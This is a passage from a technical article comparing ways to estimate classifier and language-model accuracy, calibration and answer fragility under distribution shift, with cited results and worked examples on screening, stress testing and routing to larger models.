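Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. For fog, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports $a = 0.834$ and $b = -0.228$. A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs should then get about 87% in fog, and one with 85% should get about 74%.

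Calculating those two figures requires $a$ and $b$, which come from labelled foggy photographs. Without $a$ and $b$, someone who expects a linear relationship can predict how the models will rank but not how large the drop will be.

The linear relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy after a shift doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation when they added Gaussian noise to photographs, and when they tested tumour classifiers on tissue from a new hospital. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on ordinary images had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. The relation can also reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models trained on coloured digits or satellite images with enough wrong labels did worse after the shift if their ordinary accuracy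 was higher. For the satellite images, stopping training before the models fitted the wrong labels prevented the reversal.

### Does consistency add anything?

Kalita and Singh argue that a score from ordinary data should have to predict robustness better than ordinary accuracy does, and that correlating with robustness isn't enough. Accurate models tend to have high scores anyway. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, the rank correlation between accuracy and their consistency score was 0.71.

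Kalita and Singh compared 13 models on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on held-out types of corruption with a rank correlation of 0.99. With 13 models, that allows only one or two swaps between neighbours in the ranking, which leaves very little for any other score to explain. When they held ordinary accuracy fixed, the correlation between mean consistency and accuracy under corruption was only 0.08.

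Consistency at first seemed to predict how much better a model did under corruption than the line predicted. The rank correlation was 0.79, but it depended on one badly trained model whose confidence was far lower than its accuracy. Because this model's confidence was low for every answer, it could not change much, so the model got a high consistency score of 0.949 without being especially robust to small changes. When Kalita and Singh removed the model and refitted the line on a different scale, the correlation fell to 0.19.

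With 12 models left, a correlation of 0.19 doesn't rule out a moderate true correlation. The test also covers only consistency, so an average margin might predict degradation better. But one odd model can easily create a result when each model is a single data point.

### Does good calibration carry over?

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on ordinary data usually doesn't carry over to shifted data. On handwritten digits, the method with the lowest accuracy on ordinary images gave the best probabilities once the images were heavily rotated or moved. On advertising data, the researchers simulated a shift by randomly replacing categories, such as product codes, with others. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary data then made the probabilities worse than no adjustment.

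Newer models still have this problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that such adjustments help current image models under mild corruption but can leave them worse calibrated than before under severe shifts. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners and new camera locations. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch before the shift, and they remained so after it.

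Calibration on ordinary data carried over less well to shifted data when the comparison was between ways of calibrating a model. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data gave the best calibration after the shift, but sometimes made it much worse on ordinary images. So choosing the method with the best calibration on ordinary data could mean choosing a worse one for shifted data.

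Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whole rankings of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder for four sets of satellite and aerial images, then added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels. The table gives Kendall's rank correlations.

| Ranking on clean images | Ranking after the change | Correlation |
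|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | accuracy, cloud level 3 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy | accuracy, noise level 3 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | accuracy, noise level 5 | −0.13 |
| Accuracy | calibration, cloud level 3 | 0.27 |
| Calibration | calibration, cloud level 3 | 0.07 |
| Calibration | calibration, cloud level 5 | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that about 64 of the 120 pairs of encoders keep their order, compared with the 60 expected by chance. Clean accuracy was, if anything, a better predictor of calibration under cloud than clean calibration, though 16 encoders are too few to be sure.

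Accuracy was also a much worse predictor here than in Kalita and Singh's test. One reason may be that most of these encoders started with similar accuracy, so their ranking could easily change. The noise was also so strong that average accuracy fell from 84% to 15% at level 3, leaving little accuracy to rank them by.

Models' calibration at cloud level 3, however, predicted their calibration at level 5 with a correlation of 0.72. So testing models on one level of cloud predicts their calibration at another level much better than testing them on clear images does, at least when the kind of shift is known.

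### Counting confident answers after the shift

We can estimate a model's accuracy on a new population from its confidence on unlabelled inputs from that population. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) for this. Here are ten invented answers from each population.

| Inputs | Confidences |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, labelled: 8 of 10 correct | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.50 |
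| Shifted, unlabelled | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40 |

1. Find the error rate on the ordinary inputs, which is 20%.
2. Choose a threshold that puts 20% of the ordinary confidences below it. Here 0.65 works, because only 0.60 and 0.50 are lower. These don't have to be the two wrong answers.
3. Keep the threshold and count the shifted confidences above it. There are six, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

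Two simpler methods give different estimates. Average confidence uses the model's mean confidence on the shifted inputs, which is 71%. Its error is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so it overestimates accuracy whenever the model becomes overconfident, as nearly all of Lehmann and colleagues' encoders did. Difference of confidences subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is 80%. Mean confidence fell by 11 percentage points, from 82% to 71%, so the estimate is 69%.

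Garg and colleagues compared the methods with the true accuracies. These are the average errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling on ordinary data.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, synthetic corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Animals, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
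| Animals, new kinds within the same classes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three in every row, but its error of 14.5 points on new kinds of animals is too large for most uses. Kalita and Singh also found ATC more accurate than average confidence on their corrupted photographs, with an error of 4.9 points against 9.1. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets a threshold as ATC does, but on a score that combines the predictions of two models.

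ATC can work even when a shortcut becomes more or less reliable, as Garg and colleagues prove for a toy problem. In that problem, the share of answers below the threshold matches the share of wrong answers both where the shortcut holds and where it fails, so the estimate stays accurate when the mix of the two changes. But if the genuine evidence also changes, for instance because the clearest examples disappear, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

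All three methods fail on the ten cases from the first section. Average confidence was 0.80 both before and after the change, and two answers fell below a threshold of 0.63 both times, so every method would estimate 80% accuracy when the true figure was 60%. Confidence before the change still predicted which answers would flip, with an AUROC of 0.87. The medical questions with the correct option removed are a real example of the same problem, since accuracy dropped sharply while uncertainty hardly changed.

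### Agreement between models

Baek and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often two models give the same answer, which also requires no labels. They found that when the accuracies of many neural networks fall on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks fall on nearly the same line. We can therefore fit $a$ and $b$ to the agreement rates and apply them to a model's ordinary accuracy. For fog, this fit gave $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. A model with 95% ordinary accuracy should get about 88% in fog, close to the 87% from the labelled line.

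Unlike ATC, this method lets users check whether its estimates are likely to be reliable, because if the agreement rates don't form a line, the accuracies probably don't either. On the tumour images, the R² for agreement was only 0.23, so a user would have had reason to distrust the estimates. They were off by 5.5 points on average, though ATC's were off by 11.9. The two lines seem to match only for neural networks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

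ATC, difference of confidences and agreement all need inputs from the shifted population, so they can estimate how far a model will degrade only once those inputs exist. A hospital could get a useful warning by running them on another site's stored scans before using a model there. But it couldn't use them to prepare for a scanner that nobody has installed yet.

### The same inputs, two different accuracies

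Every such estimate relies on an assumption about the shift. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs can be determined only if the available data and assumptions establish how likely each label is for each input.

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a scan shows a shadow. At the first hospital, half the patients are ill. Shadows appear on 90% of ill patients' scans and 30% of healthy patients' scans, so the model is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, 84% of scans show a shadow, which could have at least two causes.

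| What stays the same | Share of patients who are ill | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How often ill and healthy patients have a shadow | 90% | 88% |
| How likely a patient with or without a shadow is to be ill | 65% | 77% |

The unlabelled scans are identical in both cases, but accuracy rises in one and falls in the other, so any method that gets the first case right must get the second wrong. The second is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels doesn't. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes average confidence and ATC as relying on the assumption that the shift is of this kind. The hospital could check this assumption by having doctors diagnose about 100 of the new patients independently, which would usually be enough to tell 90% ill from 65%.

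## Is it better to try perturbations than to read the confidence?

Trying perturbations is usually no better than reading the confidence for finding answers that are already wrong. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, reading the top probability once detected errors better than trying six perturbations, and it was 8 to 15 times faster. Perturbations were more useful when noise or an attack had already distorted the model's confidence. They might also be better at predicting which answers will change when the inputs do, but almost all the experiments measured existing errors.

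### When trials add nothing

Suppose a model gives two images exactly the same logits but is right about one and wrong about the other. No confidence score can tell them apart. Blurring both images might, if the logits of wrong answers tend to move further. But if right and wrong answers with the same logits move in the same way, the blur reveals nothing about which is right. Kalita and Singh call this the redundancy condition:

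$$(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_6) \perp Z \mid z \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(Z=1 \mid z, S, D) = P(Z=1 \mid z)$$

Here $Z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $z$ is the vector of logits on the unperturbed image, and $\Delta_k$ is the displacement under perturbation $k$. $S$ is the perturbation consistency, and $D$ is the average change in the top probability. The left side means that, given the logits, the displacements are independent of whether the answer is right. The right side follows because $S$ and $D$ depend only on the logits and the displacements.

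Under this condition, no score that uses $S$ and $D$ can beat the best score based on the logits alone. But the top probability may not be that best score, so extra runs can still help by improving the estimate. Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, which raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.920 to 0.939. A count of changed answers would discard the sizes of those probabilities and use only whether the top option stayed the same.

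### The comparison on ordinary images

Kalita and Singh's consistency score is the average of $S$ and $1-D$. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors on unperturbed images.

| Models | Top probability | Consistency score | Perturbation consistency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks with a new final layer | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Pretrained transformers with a new final layer | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
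| Networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Wider set of 13 models | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

For the pretrained convolutional networks, the gap was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Adding both consistency measures to a statistical model that already used the top probability and margin lowered its AUROC by only 0.001.

Trying perturbations also did badly on high-confidence answers. Among answers with a top probability of at least 0.90, perturbation consistency detected errors with an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the logit margin. Stronger perturbations didn't help either. When Kalita and Singh raised all six perturbations from the mildest level to the strongest, the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

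Sometimes there is no confidence to read, because a company's model returns only its top answer. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, proposed counting how often such a model keeps its answer on altered copies of an image. If a share $s$ of the copies keep the answer, they estimate the missing probability as

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(s)}}$$

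where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same conversion as in the accuracy-on-the-line formula and $a$ is a number fitted on other images. With $a = 1.5$, an answer that survives 90% of the changes gets a probability of 87%. Using 50 randomly rotated copies per image, this gave an AUROC of about 0.88 on CIFAR-10 for each of three networks.

The formula assumes that the alterations move every image's internal features in a similar way. If they do, the share of kept answers is just another way to express the softmax probability. This fits Kalita and Singh's finding that the share adds little when the probability is available.

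### Noise and attacks

The redundancy condition can fail when the input is already corrupted. Noise can make a model confident in a wrong answer. Blurring the image removes some of that noise, so a wrong answer that depended on it may change, while a right answer with the same logits stays the same.

Kalita and Singh found this pattern on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Their consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC on four kinds of noise, but it was about 0.04 worse on blurred images. A score that used a single extra blurred copy of each image did even better on the noisy images, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the margin. Across all 19 corruptions, consistency added more when the model was more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

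To benefit from this, a user has to know how much weight to give consistency. Kalita and Singh repeatedly trained a statistical model to combine consistency with confidence, using different training images each time.

| Images used to learn the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Only other families of corruption, such as blur and weather | +0.002 |
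| Unperturbed images | +0.009 |

So the large gain requires labelled examples of a similar shift. When Kalita and Singh trained the combination on other families of shift and tested it on blur, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046. A user who doesn't know what shift to expect would gain almost nothing on noise and could do worse on blur.

Trying perturbations also helped to detect attacked images. With changes limited to 2/255, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The top probability scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack made the model very confident in the wrong answer. Measuring how much the network's internal features moved under the same six perturbations worked better than either, with an AUROC of 0.91.

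But this attacker didn't know about the detector. Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker a second goal of keeping the new answer stable under the six perturbations. These are the results for four of the networks at a limit of 4/255.

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the answer | AUROC for detecting attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

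At the highest weight, attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, so the detector's signal was reversed, but 94% of the attacks failed. A moderate weight may be the bigger threat, since 70% of the attacks still worked and detection was much weaker. Kalita and Singh tested only one such attack and don't claim that a better one would face the same trade-off.

### Future flips are a different target

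These results concern answers that are already wrong or images that someone has already altered. There is reason to expect perturbation trials to predict future flips better than confidence does, because they measure how far the model's output moves when the input changes, which a single confidence reading can't. If two correct answers have the same margin, the one that moved further in the trials looks more fragile.

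Trying perturbations would be redundant for predicting later flips only if answers that moved a lot in the trials were no more likely to flip than others with the same logits. That seems implausible if the later change resembles the trials. It is more plausible if the later change is very different. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the effects of short and very long nonsense passages were hardly related.

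A direct comparison could work like this.

1. Select answers that are correct on the unperturbed input, and record their top probability and margin.
2. Try several perturbations on each input, and record how many answers change and how far the logits move.
3. Apply a perturbation that wasn't among the trials, and record which answers flip.
4. Compare the AUROCs of confidence, trials and both together, with the same number of model runs for each.

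If answers are sampled, the comparison also needs a repeat run to account for answers that flip by chance. Kalita and Singh saved the logits for every unperturbed and perturbed image, so they could already do much of this comparison. For the images each model got right, they could use five perturbations as trials and the sixth as the test.

Some language-model studies do measure how often answers flip. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports how often paraphrasing a question changes a model's answer from correct to incorrect. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the least confident third of correct answers flipped most often under pressure (9.3%), even though confidence hardly predicted whether answers were correct.

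### Several wordings of one question

For language models, the obvious perturbation to try is a paraphrase. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether a fixed number of sampled answers gives a better uncertainty estimate when the samples are spread over several wordings of a question instead of one. They measured uncertainty by how widely the answers' embeddings were scattered. These are the AUROCs for detecting GPT-3.5's errors on two sets of factual questions.

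| Samples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, six samples | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| Six wordings, one sample each | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| One wording, twelve samples | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| Six wordings, two samples each | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six samples from different wordings did slightly better than twelve from the same wording, so someone who already plans to sample repeatedly should probably vary the wording. The benefit depends on the model. Spreading twelve samples over six wordings on TriviaQA raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. All three models tested are old, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording.

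Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the scatter came from differences between wordings. With two wordings and six samples of each, that share would be about 17% by chance. On TriviaQA, it was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. This comes closer to measuring fragility, but it doesn't show how often a correct answer became wrong.

A better confidence estimate from one wording of a question may be worth more than ordinary estimates from several wordings. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a small network to estimate answer probabilities from a language model's internal states. They averaged its estimates over paraphrases and used the averages to build sets of options meant to include the right answer. These sets were up to two to four times smaller than sets built from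 the model's raw probabilities, but most of the reduction came from the small network. Paraphrasing mainly helped keep the sets stable when the question's wording changed. Using six paraphrases took 23 to 83 times as long as one plain reading of the model's confidence, mostly because of the time spent writing the paraphrases.

### Does instability reveal a hard question?

Perturbation trials may partly measure how hard a question is for any model. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined difficulty in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* as the share of other models that got a question wrong. They rewrote competition maths problems in seven ways, such as reordering the premises or translating the text into Chinese, and measured how often a model's seven answers disagreed.

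In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered E to an algebra problem. On the seven rewrites, it answered E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer twice. Only four of the 21 pairs of answers agree (one pair of Es and three pairs of As), so the inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81. Three-quarters of the reference models got this problem wrong.

The next table gives the rank correlations between several signals and difficulty, using only problems that the model had answered correctly.

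| Signal | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|
| Length of the solution | 0.54 |
| Inconsistency over seven rewrites | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy over seven samples | 0.44 |
| Average token entropy | 0.14 |

The length of the solution did at least as well as the rewrites and takes no extra work to measure. Token entropy did badly, but it averages over every word of the reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about the margin of the final answer. Difficulty is also different from fragility. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text hurt performance on different questions in different models, so a measure of which questions are hard for all models may miss many that are fragile for one.

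### A warning from the question's own words

The question itself could also help predict errors before the model answers. A language model assigns a probability to each word of its input, and low-probability words may show where it will misread. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used these probabilities to predict errors on five datasets of idioms, metaphors and similar expressions, with tasks such as deciding whether a sentence uses an idiom literally.

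The researchers trained small classifiers on measures such as how surprising each word was and how uncertain the model was about the next one. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, simpler measures of the input's likelihood had an F1 of zero on four of the five datasets. The better of the two types of classifier scored between 6% and 34% on those four, and between 12% and 40% when the researchers also marked the figurative phrase. The classifiers therefore have some predictive value, but ordinary questions don't come with their risky phrases marked.

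The much higher scores for small models are less informative. Llama-3.2-1B had an F1 of 98.9% on one dataset, but flagging every answer would achieve the same score if 97.8% of them were wrong. The new measures never beat the best simple one for this model. Mi and colleagues also predicted only errors the models already make. A strange phrase might show where an edit would do the most harm, but testing that would require editing the sentences and counting how many answers change.

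### A screen for 1,000 correct answers

Suppose a company has 1,000 correct answers, and 50 of them will flip when users make typos. That 5% rate is about what Yu and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B on heavily misspelled French. The company flags every answer whose probability margin is below a threshold, and a person spends three minutes reviewing each flagged answer.

| Flag margins below | Answers flagged | Flips caught | Flips missed | Review time | Extra minutes per extra flip caught |
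|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 22 | 28 | 5 hours | 14 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 34 | 16 | 10 hours | 25 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 43 | 7 | 20 hours | 67 |
| no limit | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 hours | 257 |

The margin predicts these flips with an AUROC of about 0.81, within the range estimated for the French test. At a threshold of 0.4, 17% of flagged answers flip, compared with 2% of the rest. Reviewing answers at random would take an hour to find each flip, so the screen is a large improvement up to that threshold. But answers with margins between 0.4 and 0.6 flip only 4.5% of the time, so reviewing them is slightly worse than reviewing at random.

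In practice, the company wouldn't know which answers were correct. If the model was right 80% of the time, there would also be 250 wrong answers. If 130 of those had margins below 0.4, reviewing them would take another 6.5 hours. That review would be worthwhile because it would uncover existing errors.

Trying six perturbations on all 1,000 answers would take 6,000 extra model runs. Trying them only on the 200 flagged answers would take 1,200, and might show which of the 166 stable ones don't need a person to review them. The company would have to measure how well this worked, because a fragile answer can pass all six trials and still fail when the input changes in another way.

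### Review, stress tests and larger models

The best score depends on what happens to the answers it flags.

| Use | What the score needs to predict | Cost of a needless flag |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an answer to a person | that it is wrong, or will be wrong on a version that matters | the reviewer's time |
| Choosing items for a stress test | that some perturbation will flip it | a few model runs |
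| Passing a case to a larger model | that the larger model will be right where the smaller one is wrong | one larger-model run, and perhaps the loss of a correct answer |

A person who reviews the 34 fragile answers in the screen will find no errors, because the answers are all correct today. The review prevents a later failure only if the company acts on it, for example by storing the confirmed answer and reusing it when someone rewords the question. If each answer is used once, on the input as given, the goal is to detect errors, and reading the confidence once is the sensible default.

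Baseline uncertainty is better suited to choosing which answers to stress test, because a false alarm wastes only a little testing and the test shows whether the answer flips. Testing the least confident answers should find the most flips per run, but someone who tests only those will never find the confident answers that depend on a shortcut. In the invented screen, a random 100 of the 600 answers with the largest margins would contain only about one flip, but the margin couldn't have predicted it. It therefore makes sense to use most runs on answers with small margins and some on a random sample of the rest.

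Passing cases to a larger model is harder to do well with repeated trials because the trials can use up the savings. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, calculated the break-even point. If the small model runs $k$ times per question, a share $r$ of questions goes to the larger model, and one larger-model run costs $\gamma$ times as much as a small one, then the system is cheaper than always using the larger model only if

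$$k + r\gamma < \gamma, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

Sampling the smaller model ten times per question and passing 10% of questions to the larger model saves money over sending it every question only if the larger model costs more than 11.1 times as much per answer. Reading the smaller model's confidence once instead lowers that threshold to about 1.1 times.

Pishehvar and colleagues also point out that passing a small model's errors to a larger model isn't always worthwhile, because the larger model may fail too. In Bao and colleagues' tests on competition maths, a stronger model improved accuracy by 46 percentage points on the second-hardest group of questions and by 33 on the hardest, but did 6 points worse than the small models on the easiest. Bao and colleagues therefore passed on questions with middling consistency over seven rewrites. This beat the best alternative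 by 0.3 to 4.4 points, though 0.3 points on their 280 test questions is about one answer.

Reading a model's confidence takes little compute, but confidence can fail as a signal when the inputs change. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, built a system in which a small image classifier answers if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise passes the image to a larger one. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the system was 92.2% accurate, close to the larger model's 94.1%, and used about 60% as much energy as that model. Under noise, its accuracy fell to between 38% and 58%.

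At the mildest noise level, the larger model was still right 84% of the time, so the system failed mainly because it kept too many of the wrong images. The quality of its choices fell from 0.69 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Mitra and colleagues estimate that this lowered accuracy by about 19 points. On the 100-class version of the task, severe noise reduced both models to about 10% accuracy or less, so better choices could have helped very little.

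When the images got worse gradually over 30 frames, accuracy fell to between 80% and 85% even though the system's answers changed less often from frame to frame, so the steadier answers were not a sign of robustness. The small model became more confident as its inputs got worse, and the share of images passed on dropped from about 50% to between 34% and 39%.

A system like this uses the model's confidence on whatever version of the input arrives, so it depends on the same confidence indicating the same accuracy after the input changes. This failed in Yu and colleagues' French text test. When Qwen3-14B's confidence was between 40% and 50%, 51% of its answers were right on the original questions and 34% on the heavily misspelled ones, although its average confidence in that range was about 46% both times. A threshold chosen on the original questions would treat both groups alike.

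Kalita and Singh's results suggest that running the small model again on a blurred copy, and passing the image to the larger model if the answer changes, might help with noisy images. That would raise $k$ only from 1 to 2, so the larger model would need to use just over twice as much energy as the small one. But the second run would probably waste energy on clean images, and it might lead to worse choices about which images to pass on if the camera was out of focus instead of noisy.
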